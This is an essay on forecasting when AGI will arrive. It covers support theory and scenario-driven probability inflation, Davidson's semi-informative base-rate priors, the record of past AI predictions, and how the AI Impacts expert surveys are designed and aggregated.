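Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, confirmed that when causes are left out of a fault tree, people assign too little of their probability to "all other problems". They tested whether this happens because people fail to think of the missing causes, are unsure what the category covers, or trust the diagram too much. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't fully correct for what was missing. An incomplete list may therefore mislead an AI researcher less than a newspaper reader, but still mislead them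 to some extent.

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a general explanation. The theory holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If exactly one of A and B is true, the probability someone gives to A is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A, the strength of the evidence the person sees in its favour. The theory's main assumption is that a broad description usually gets less support than a list of its parts. For example, "AGI arrives after 2036" gets less support than a description that lists a shortage of chips, a fall in investment, a war over Taiwan and a missing scientific idea as possible causes. Listing the parts, called unpacking, raises the judged probability of the unpacked outcome and lowers that of its rival.

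The effect has appeared among professionals in several fields. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced accountants judged a hypothesis about a client to be more than twice as likely after it was split into four that together were equivalent to it. The experiment closest to a question about timelines is in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), which described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician was given one of four periods and estimated the probability that the patient would die in it.

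| When the patient dies | Average probability |
|---|---|
| During this hospital stay | 14% |
| After leaving hospital, but within a year | 26% |
| After one to ten years | 55% |
| After more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The four periods cover every possibility, so the physicians' probabilities should have added up to 100%. The total was higher because each physician gave too much weight to the period they were asked about and too little to the ones they had to think of for themselves. If separate groups of AI experts each estimated the probability that AGI arrives in a different one of four such periods, their total could be too high for the same reason.

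When there are only two possibilities, the problem no longer shows up in the total. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students for the chance that this patient would survive his hospital stay and another for the chance that he would die, the averages were 78% and 21%. A forecaster's probabilities for AGI before and after 2036 may also add up to about 100%, even if the forecaster thought harder about one side than the other.

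Respondents might take the mention of an outcome as a hint that it is likely. The physicians had little reason to read it that way, since they knew that colleagues were judging other periods. The effect also appeared in earlier experiments in which participants knew that the hypothesis had been picked at random.

Strong evidence can push these totals further above 100%. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 people at Stanford that certain students were each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. The participants learned one course that a student had taken and judged the probability that the student was majoring in each subject. Only seven participants gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which fit all four subjects,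 than when it was physics or French literature, which fit none of them well.

Their explanation is that people look less carefully at the alternatives when the outcome they are judging, A, has strong support. They modelled this by multiplying the combined support for the alternatives by a weight, w = 1 − b × s(A), which falls as s(A), the support for A, rises. Suppose b is 0.2 and four possible arrival periods for AGI each have a support of 1. The weight is 0.8, each period gets 1/(1 + 0.8 × 3), or 29%, and the total is 118%. Now suppose an impressive new model doubles the support for all four. The weight falls to 0.6, each period gets 2/(2 + 0.6 × 6), or 36%, and the total rises to 143%.

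The new model fits all four periods equally well, so by Bayes' rule it should leave their probabilities unchanged. In the example, anyone who considers only the earliest period raises its probability from 29% to 36% and feels that the evidence has confirmed an early date.

### When only one side gets a story

Support theory also predicts that telling a detailed story for only one outcome raises its judged probability. Suppose a person starts with a support of 3 for AGI by 2036 and 7 for a later date or never, and that unpacking either outcome doubles its support.

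| What the person unpacks | Support for early arrival | Support for late arrival | Probability of early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Early arrival only | 6 | 7 | 46% |
| Late arrival only | 3 | 14 | 18% |
| Both outcomes | 6 | 14 | 30% |

Unpacking only early arrival has the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, although the person has learned nothing about AI. A detailed story of stagnation also shifts the estimate without new evidence. It might describe how scaling stops producing gains in 2028, investors sell their shares, companies cancel data centres and AGI is delayed until the 2060s. Someone who hears only this story lowers their probability of early arrival from 30% to 18%.

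People experienced in planning searches for missing persons have shown the same effect. They judged a lost person more likely to have left the search area if they had first listed ways this could have happened than if they had first listed explanations in which the person was still there.

People are sometimes right to change their minds after reading a scenario, though. Redelmeier and colleagues distinguish between reminding people of something they had overlooked and drawing attention to something they knew. For example, a doctor may forget a disease but will not forget that a patient might live for more than ten years. Similarly, a reader who has never considered that AI might speed up AI research learns an argument from *AI 2027* and may be right to revise their forecast. A reader who already knew the argument and had weighed it properly should give about the same probability as before.

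Even so, stories tend to make early arrival seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. Early AGI is often presented as a plan that works. Late AGI could result from any of many obstacles, and a story about one of them covers only a small part of the probability of late arrival.

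Scenarios that people imagine themselves can also affect their judgements. Derek Koehler reviewed the research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that people become more confident in a hypothesis after a task that makes them temporarily treat it as true, such as explaining or imagining it. In an experiment before the American presidential election of 1976, for example, people who imagined one candidate winning then thought that candidate more likely to win. Koehler's explanation was that people start to interpret the evidence as if the hypothesis were true and find it hard to switch back. People who write a scenario spend far longer treating it as true than its readers do.

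Adding detail can also make an event seem less likely. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which unpacking an event often had this effect, especially when people could already easily bring the details to mind. The extra detail made the event seem more complex, which people took as a sign that it was unlikely. Other experiments found that listing only improbable examples of an event can lower its judged probability. *AI 2027* might therefore raise a newcomer's estimate while making a specialist more doubtful. Readers who dismiss its date because the story has so many details may be judging that date too unlikely.

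### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts, tested whether scenarios could improve their judgement. He describes the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). One exercise was about the future of Canada, at a time when Quebec might have seceded, and another was about Japan's. The experts judged how likely various broad outcomes were and considered more detailed ways each might come about.

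Tetlock hoped that asking experts to consider several scenarios would correct their overconfidence, since an expert who can imagine only one future is likely to be too sure of it. Instead, the experts found so many of the scenarios convincing that the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%.

Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many ideas and tolerate contradictions between them. Foxes forecast better in the rest of his research, but the scenarios distorted their probability judgements more, because they could see how almost any of the stories might come true. Hedgehogs rejected stories that conflicted with their big idea, which protected them from the error.

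Tetlock found scenarios more useful for thinking about the past. Experts who worked through other ways the Cuban missile crisis could have ended became less sure that its peaceful ending had been inevitable. This corrected some of their hindsight bias, although detailed alternatives again tended to inflate their probability estimates.

His results suggest that someone who reads *AI 2027* and then an equally good story of stagnation may end up thinking that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 70% chance of arriving after 2050. Reading both sides helps only if the reader then weighs the two outcomes against each other, so that their probabilities total no more than 100%.

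### What reduces the error

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston studied people with strong views on capital punishment. Such people tend to accept research that supports their view and find faults in research that doesn't. Asking them to be as fair as possible made little difference. The bias largely disappeared when the psychologists told them to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. A forecaster who sees a high score on a new benchmark could similarly ask whether a low score would have seemed like good evidence for long timelines. This question helps people weigh evidence, but it doesn't tell them how much probability to give possibilities they haven't listed.

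In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that people who explained how one outcome might happen came to think it more likely. Explaining a different outcome afterwards reduced this bias, even when the second outcome wasn't the direct opposite of the first, but only if it was plausible. By this standard, a believer in short timelines gains little from writing a story in which all AI research stops next year. A more useful exercise would be to explain how benchmark scores, revenue and data centres could all keep growing until 2035 without leading to AGI.

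The probability people give an outcome can depend on which other outcomes are listed, even when their probabilities add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, and told them that she had only one condition and that their probabilities should total 100%. One group judged gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other group's list also named appendicitis and two more diagnoses, and this group gave those three diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average probability for gastroenteritis was 31% in the group with the short list and 16% in the group with the longer one.

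Scaling the answers down doesn't solve this either. Dividing the four probabilities for the heart patient by 1.64 makes them add up to 100% and lowers the estimated chance that he lives for more than ten years from 69% to 42%. But this assumes the physicians overestimated every period in the same proportion. If another group had judged "ten to twenty years" and "more than twenty years" separately, the scaled probability of surviving more than ten years would probably have been higher.

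Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities that are about equally specific. A forecaster who describes three routes to early AGI should also describe several ways it could arrive late, then divide 100% among all of them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a continuing survey of AI forecasts, shows its members scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress together, so the rapid scenario is at least not the only one they see. Someone must still choose how many early and late scenarios to include, because no rule of probability determines this.

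Changing the wording of a question can also reduce errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. The second number can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, the share who made the error fell to 31%. Asking how many of 100 men fit each description, instead of what percentage, reduced it to 25%, and making both changes reduced it to 11%.

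Forecasters could borrow this method by imagining 100 futures that fit today's evidence, counting those in which AGI arrives by 2030, and then counting how many of those also include AI that automates AI research. This should make them less likely to rate the detailed scenario as more probable than AGI by 2030 alone. It helps less with the accuracy of the counts, because nobody can survey possible futures the way one can survey men in British Columbia.

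### Planning without a ranking

Tversky and Kahneman called scenarios "highly misleading" as the main tool for assessing probabilities, but thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible. A planner may need them only for those two purposes.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in detail that governments should include early AGI among the futures they plan for and stop debating precise probabilities. They compare AGI with a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Defence planners prepare for such events because they are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle, without first agreeing on how likely they are. Three language models did the primary drafting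 of the report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised the work.

The report also suggests deciding in advance which events would trigger a change of plan, such as AI becoming able to complete without help software projects that last several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Some policies can wait for evidence, such as help for workers once AI visibly affects their jobs. Sarma and colleagues add that decision-makers often ignore forecasts because they can't learn from a bare 20% what their own actions would change. They would rather have conditional forecasts, such as how timelines would shift under different investment or diplomatic policies.

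This is a good defence of contingency plans, which are cheap and which a government can leave unused. It is a weaker defence of measures that take longer to prepare than the warning period the trigger provides. The report notes that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some credible forecasters expect, much of the preparation it describes may come too late. Planners also have to judge probabilities, because no agency can prepare for everything. Calling a scenario plausible means giving it a rough probability, and a vivid story can inflate that estimate.

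Such inflation sometimes affects decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions. But in *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), unpacking raised people's estimates of the carbon emissions from travel but had no direct effect on whether they would switch from flying to the train.

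Probabilities matter most when one choice rules out another and each suits a different date. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two programmes. Emergency safeguards are worth 100 if AGI comes by 2036 and 20 if it comes later. Training a new generation of researchers is worth 10 if AGI comes early and 80 if it comes late. The two are equally good when the chance of early arrival is 40%, so the funder should choose the safeguards at any higher probability, even if late arrival is more likely. The funder should therefore train researchers at 30% and pay for safeguards at 46%, and in the support theory example the difference between those probabilities came entirely from hearing one side's story.

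## Davidson's base-rate calculation and the choice of reference class

A forecaster who distrusts plausible stories about how AI will develop can start with a base-rate calculation, such as the one Davidson (2021) made for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which is usually taken as the start of AI research. Once a year this person learns only how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether AGI has arrived. Davidson asked how likely AGI should seem to this person.

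Davidson defines AGI as a program, or a collection of programs, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Most of his figures are for the end of 2036, to allow comparison with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate. His central estimate is 8%, the figure Karnofsky later cited.

The person in isolation doesn't know what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving or what AI researchers expect. Davidson left this out because he wanted a prior that people could then adjust using that evidence. He calls it semi-informative because it draws on general knowledge, such as how long ambitious research tends to take, but not on knowledge of AI's methods or achievements.

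### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which equals the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. Using the share without these two days would make a sunrise tomorrow certain, which is absurd after only three sunrises.

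One can apply the rule to AGI by treating each year of research since 1956 as a failed trial, which gives 64 failures by 2020. Adding the two imaginary trials makes the chance of success 1 in 66 for the next year and 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

Davidson considers this far too high. Before any research has taken place, the rule gives a 50% chance that the first year produces AGI and a 91% chance that the first ten years do. Hardly anyone would expect that of an ambitious research project. The ten-year probability also depends on the trial length, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials.

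His solution is to keep the rule but replace the initial 1 in 2 with a lower figure, the first-trial probability. If this is 1/m and n years have failed, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(m + n). The chance that all of the next k years fail is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

(m + n − 1)/(m + n) × (m + n)/(m + n + 1) × … × (m + n + k − 2)/(m + n + k − 1) = (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1)

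The chance of success within k years is therefore:

k / (m + n + k − 1)

By 2026, 70 years had passed without AGI. With Davidson's preferred value of m = 300, the chance of AGI within the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. With Laplace's value of m = 2, it is 10/81, or 12.3%.

Both calculations include the same 70 years of failure, but those failures lower the annual chance much more in Laplace's, from 1/2 to 1/72, than in the one with m = 300, where it falls from 1/300 to 1/370. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means expecting in 1956 that AGI was as likely as not to take more than 299 years, so 70 years without success are not very surprising. Davidson concludes that "we've been trying for ages" can't justify a probability for 2036 much below 5%. A lower probability needs another reason, such as thinking from the outset that AGI would take many centuries.

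The table applies the formula from 2026 to three dates.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 5.3% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| 1/50 | 3.3% | 7.8% | 10.5% |
| 1/100 | 2.3% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| 1/300 | 1.1% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

For a fixed date, the denominator stays the same because each year without AGI adds one to n and subtracts one from k. With m = 300, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 16/379 in 2020 and is 10/379 in 2026, so it falls by about a quarter of a percentage point with each such year.

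### Choosing the reference class

Davidson based the first-trial probability on four reference classes, each of which resembles AGI in a different way.

| Reference class | What the cases suggest | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop | 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years | About 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
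| Technologies that transform work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| High-impact technologies that scientists are trying to build today | Of ten such projects, fewer than one will probably succeed in a decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 open conjectures a year | About 1/170 |

Davidson gave most weight to the ambitious technologies and least to the conjectures, which have the best data but resemble AGI least. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

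This is an example of the general reference-class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data don't determine which one to use. Reviewers of the report suggested several other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time from first conceiving of a technology to building it, as with computers between Babbage and Turing. Davidson didn't work out what first-trial probabilities these classes would give.

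With a 2036 cut-off, long timelines are much more probable than short ones whichever reference class one picks, as long as each trial is a year and the count starts in 1956. Under those assumptions, even a first-trial probability close to 1 gives only a 12.5% probability of AGI by then. The choice of class still matters a great deal to a planner, because it can change the probability of AGI by 2036 more than tenfold.

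The estimate also depends on when the count starts. Davidson considered starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as his colleague estimated the human brain has. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the 2020 estimate for 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. A sceptic could instead argue that people have always tried to automate their work, and start in 5000 BC, which lowers the estimate to 0.22%. Davidson replied that a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technological progress than a year today. When he weighted each year by its progress, the period before 1956 counted as 139 trials instead of nearly 7,000, and the estimate rose to 5%.

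A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that introduced the report, pointed out that the same prior should apply to other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, or medicine that extends life faster than people age. This is a good test of the method, because a prior that predicts many such breakthroughs must be too generous. Davidson's own version of the test is in the third row of the table, and it is one of his reasons for keeping the first-trial probability below 1/100.

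Another objection is that the "first trial" has no clear meaning. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to the report, thought this made the prior "useless". Research is certainly not a series of draws with fixed odds, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. But the first-trial probability doesn't have to describe a real event. A forecaster can choose it so that the chance of success in the first 100 years is, say, 25%, and the result is then almost the same whether a trial lasts a month or a year.

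Davidson also built versions in which AGI requires several achievements, which makes success very unlikely in the early decades. When he held the chance of success in the first 100 years fixed, these versions changed the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two and usually raised it. He assumed nothing in them about how many achievements are still missing, so only one might be. If someone knew that three independent achievements were missing, the estimate would fall sharply. Even with Laplace's generous 20% for each, the chance in 2020 of getting all three by 2036 would have been 0.8%. But knowing how many are missing requires a judgement about present AI systems, which the method excludes.

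### Counting research and computing power instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI probably brings more progress toward AGI than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done, measured in researcher-years. He used percentages because ideas tend to get harder to find, and because nobody knows even roughly how much research AGI requires. If each researcher-year were a trial, the field's rapid growth would put most of the probability into a period of about twenty years.

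He then needed a first-trial probability for the new unit. He reasoned that his estimate of 1/300 a year suited a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average rate for American research. AI was growing faster, at about 11% a year judging by the number of published papers. At constant growth rates, the number of 1% steps in a year is proportional to the logarithm of the growth factor. Since log 1.11 / log 1.043 is about 2.5, a year of AI research counts as about two and a half years of research in a field growing at the average rate.

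The formula for yearly trials still works after this conversion. The 64 years of failure up to 2020 become 159 failed trials, the 16 years to 2036 become 40 future trials, and the probability is 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%. This matches Davidson's result and is nearly double the 4.2% he got by counting calendar years. Faster growth adds both failed and future trials. Because the first-trial probability is so low, the extra failures lower the odds only slightly, while the extra future trials raise the chance of success almost in proportion.

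Davidson got even higher figures when he defined a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. To relate computing power to research, he used an OpenAI analysis of an image-recognition test. It found that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. The total amount of AI research had roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power.

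Davidson assumed that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. He put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 7% if the largest development effort cost $100 million by then, and at 13% if it cost $100 billion. He also averaged in comparisons with the computation a human brain does by age 30 and the computation all animal nervous systems did during evolution, which brought his central estimate for this method to 15%. He acknowledged that these comparisons depart from the spirit of the exercise, since they are guesses about what AGI requires.

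### The combined estimates and the years since 2020

Davidson averaged the versions. He gave each an initial weight and then reduced the weight of those that had made AGI by 2020 likely. For example, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 12% if the first-trial probability is 1/10, and 61% if it is 1/100. If these two versions start with equal weight, they end with 17% and 83% of the weight.

| | Low | Central | High |
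|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (per year) | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a start later than 1956 | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
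| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson chose the weights by intuition, and described the low and high columns as quite extreme because each combines several independent choices in the same direction. Long timelines are still more probable in every column, whether the cut-off is 2036 or 2100. The central estimate rises by half a percentage point a year until 2036 and by less than a fifth of a point a year afterwards, partly because Davidson assumed that research and spending on computing would then grow more slowly, so each 1% step would take longer.

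These figures date from the end of 2020. For readers who were already sure in 2021 that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025, Davidson also calculated a version that assumes it didn't, which lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Those years have now passed without AGI, so the lower figure is the right starting point. Raising it to 50% would take evidence about AI itself with a likelihood ratio of about 21, nearly twice what the original 8% required.

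The 4.6% still relies on his projections of research and computing power, which a full update would replace with what actually happened. In the version based on research, the probability from 2026 of AGI by 2036 is 5.0% if the total amount of research kept growing at 11% a year after 2020. With 21% growth since 2020 instead, the probability is 8.5% if that rate continues until 2036 and 4.9% if it falls back to 11% now. The past surge makes almost no difference because it produced only a few more failed trials. Most of the effect comes from future growth, which depends on how long investors and governments keep paying for it.

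### The record of past predictions

Many people prefer to use earlier predictions of AI as the reference class. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when AI would arrive. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years in the future, and the experts contradicted one another considerably. If forecasters in every decade tend to say "about twenty years", their answers contain little information about when AI will arrive.

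The paper also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which people still quote as proof that nobody knows anything about the subject. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this mistaken finding to an error in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016), in his own piece of the same title, confirmed this and explained that the way he had coded the data had been misunderstood. The correction removes the evidence that expertise is worthless here, though it doesn't show that experts predict well.

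The predictions may not represent what researchers believed, either. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI timeline predictions* noted that people are more likely to talk about timelines in public if they expect short ones. A 1970s survey by Donald Michie covered about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980, and most of the computer scientists in it didn't expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to count this survey as a single prediction.

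Past predictions about AI have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases, including the Dartmouth conference and a critique by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In a talk about the earlier study, Armstrong said the Dartmouth group had predicted something close to AGI after a few months of work. Nine years later, Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached the limit of its potential. Armstrong advised widening the error bars, which would lead some forecasters to assign less probability to the next few years and others to assign more.

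Failed predictions of AGI aren't independent trials, because they all failed for the same reason, which is that AGI hadn't arrived. Until it does, every prediction whose date has passed must be wrong, whether AGI is two years away or two hundred. If fifty people had predicted AGI for various dates before 2020, Laplace's rule would give the next prediction a 1 in 52 chance of being right, but only by treating the fifty failures as independent. The 70 failed years in Davidson's formula already include the fact that AGI hasn't arrived, so anyone who lowers Davidson's estimate because past predictions failed is counting the same failure twice. The record of failed predictions is a better guide to how far to trust a confident forecaster than to how hard AGI is to build.

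### Broken promises and the view from 2018

In 2025 one sceptic cited more recent failed predictions to argue that near-term AGI has essentially no chance. Amodei had predicted in March of that year that AI would write 90% of code by September at the latest. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, had predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within five years. Car companies had promised that fully self-driving vehicles would be common well before 2025. None of these predictions came true on time, and the sceptic concluded that people should doubt claims that AI will soon do things far harder than coding, radiology or driving. The sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years at much less than 0.1%. This estimate used a strict definition of AGI, which requires AI to learn from as few examples as a human and to be at least as reliable, adaptable and creative.

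These cases are a reason to be wary of dates given by company executives and famous scientists. We can't calculate a base rate from them, because the sceptic picked them for having failed. A fair count would include the predictions that came true, and the times when someone said AI wouldn't manage a task for decades and it did so in a few years. It would also distinguish a promise that comes true a year late from one that never does.

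Under Davidson's formula, 0.1% is an extreme base rate. After 69 failed years, a 0.1% chance over the next seven corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1 in 6,900, or a median expectation in 1956 of nearly seven thousand years. Davidson thought a first-trial probability below 1 in 3,000 would be hard to justify. His preferred 1/300 gives 1.9% over the same seven years, and lowering that to 0.1% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 19 against early arrival. The sceptic did offer evidence of this kind, arguing that language models mostly memorise, fail at practical work and gain less and less from scale. The case for 0.1% depends on those arguments, because past broken promises aren't enough to support it.

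The sceptic had also claimed that if language models fail, a new approach is extremely unlikely to get from first idea to AGI within seven years. One respondent pointed out that in 2018 the best AI couldn't pass a science test for 13-year-olds. A forecaster then would have called it extremely unlikely that an approach found in only a paper or two would, within seven years, attract hundreds of billions of dollars, pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but this happened. The respondent thought it reasonable to start from a probability of about 50% that a new approach would reach AGI within seven years, and added that researchers now have far more computing power and better software than in 2018.

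The sceptic answered that language models still weren't AGI after those seven years. If they do lead to AGI, even believers in short timelines expect the whole process to take nine years or more, and if they don't, the example shows only that a lot can change in seven years. The sceptic also pointed out that about four decades passed between the invention of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and its breakthrough in image recognition. When pressed on why seven years was so unlikely, the sceptic said it was an intuition from watching the field.

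The 2018 example is a strong reason to reject a figure like 0.1%, since the same reasoning would have failed badly within the careers of people now working on AI. But it is a single case, which its author chose because it was surprising, and it doesn't support 50%. Some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more, but that doesn't justify starting at even odds. The same assumption, used in Laplace's rule, led to a prediction of AGI in 1957. The 50% also applies only to an approach that leads to AGI, and nobody knows whether anyone has found one yet.

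### What a base rate can settle

Davidson's method provides a starting point and a check on overconfidence. If the starting point is the updated estimate of 4.6%, someone who gives AGI by 2036 a probability of 90% should be able to name evidence that is almost 190 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. They may have such evidence, but the growth of computing power can't be a large part of it, because Davidson's estimate already takes that growth into account.

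A base rate can't replace this evidence. The yearly version of the calculation would put the chance of AGI in the coming year at about 1 in 370 whether AGI were one year away or every AI company had just gone bankrupt. Davidson warned that his near-term figures were probably too high, because the systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. If today's systems are close, the same kind of evidence could now raise the estimate. He also thought such a prior was less useful when people can measure how far they have come toward a goal and how fast they are moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. Much of the disagreement about timelines is over whether anyone can measure this for AGI.

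Updated for 2025, Davidson's central estimate implies a probability of AGI of roughly 2% by the end of 2030 and 5–6% by the end of 2040. The 2030 figure is interpolated linearly between zero in 2025 and 4.6% in 2036. The 2040 figure is interpolated between 4.6% in 2036 and about 17% in 2100, which is his 20% estimate after the same update.

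## The AI Impacts surveys and the effect of question wording

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about how they expect AI to progress. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running survey of its kind.

### The sample, the questions and the dates

AI Impacts invites people based on where they have published, so it doesn't have to judge who counts as an expert. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, which went to researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Since 2023, AI Impacts has used five conferences and a journal. For the latest round, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news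 site Portfolio. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The best-known question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents, chosen at random, get a question about "full automation of labour", which is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups are told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage.

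| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | All tasks: 50% chance by | All occupations: 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

With a cut-off of 2036, long timelines are more probable in every row for both questions. With a cut-off of 2050, the two latest surveys make short timelines more probable when the question is about tasks, but long timelines more probable when it is about occupations.

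These milestones are very demanding, because AI could be transformative while people were still better at some kinds of manual work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019 that used a less demanding milestone. Respondents forecast when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

The forecast date for tasks moved 18 years earlier between the 2022 and December 2024 surveys. AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical, so the wording can't explain the change. Adding four venues in 2023 might explain part of it, but the 2023 survey was also the first after the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts published the latest answers more than 18 months after collecting them, so they can't reflect anything AI systems did in 2025 or 2026.

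### How individual answers become one date

AI Impacts collects three points on each respondent's probability distribution. Half of the respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and, for each, name the year by which the milestone is that likely to have been reached. The other half get three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years from now, and give the probability that the milestone will have been reached by each.

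It then fits a curve to each person's points, using a family of curves called gamma distributions, and averages the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i's curve gives to arrival by year t, the group's probability is:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Both steps require choices. Adamczewski (2024) tested them on the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that match every answer exactly and found that the group's dates hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

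The choice between mean and median matters much more. Suppose three people give AI a 2%, 10% and 75% chance of reaching a milestone by 2040, and a 30%, 90% and 99% chance by 2100. For 2040, the mean is 29% and the median is 10%. For 2100, the mean is 73% and the median is 90%. A few high estimates pull the mean above the median at early dates, and a few low estimates pull it below the median at late ones.

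The mean was also higher than the median in the real answers. Among people asked directly for the chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years, the mean was 18% and the median 10%. For full automation of labour within fifty years, the mean was 25% and the median again 10%. Reporting the mean therefore makes early arrival look considerably more likely than reporting the median does.

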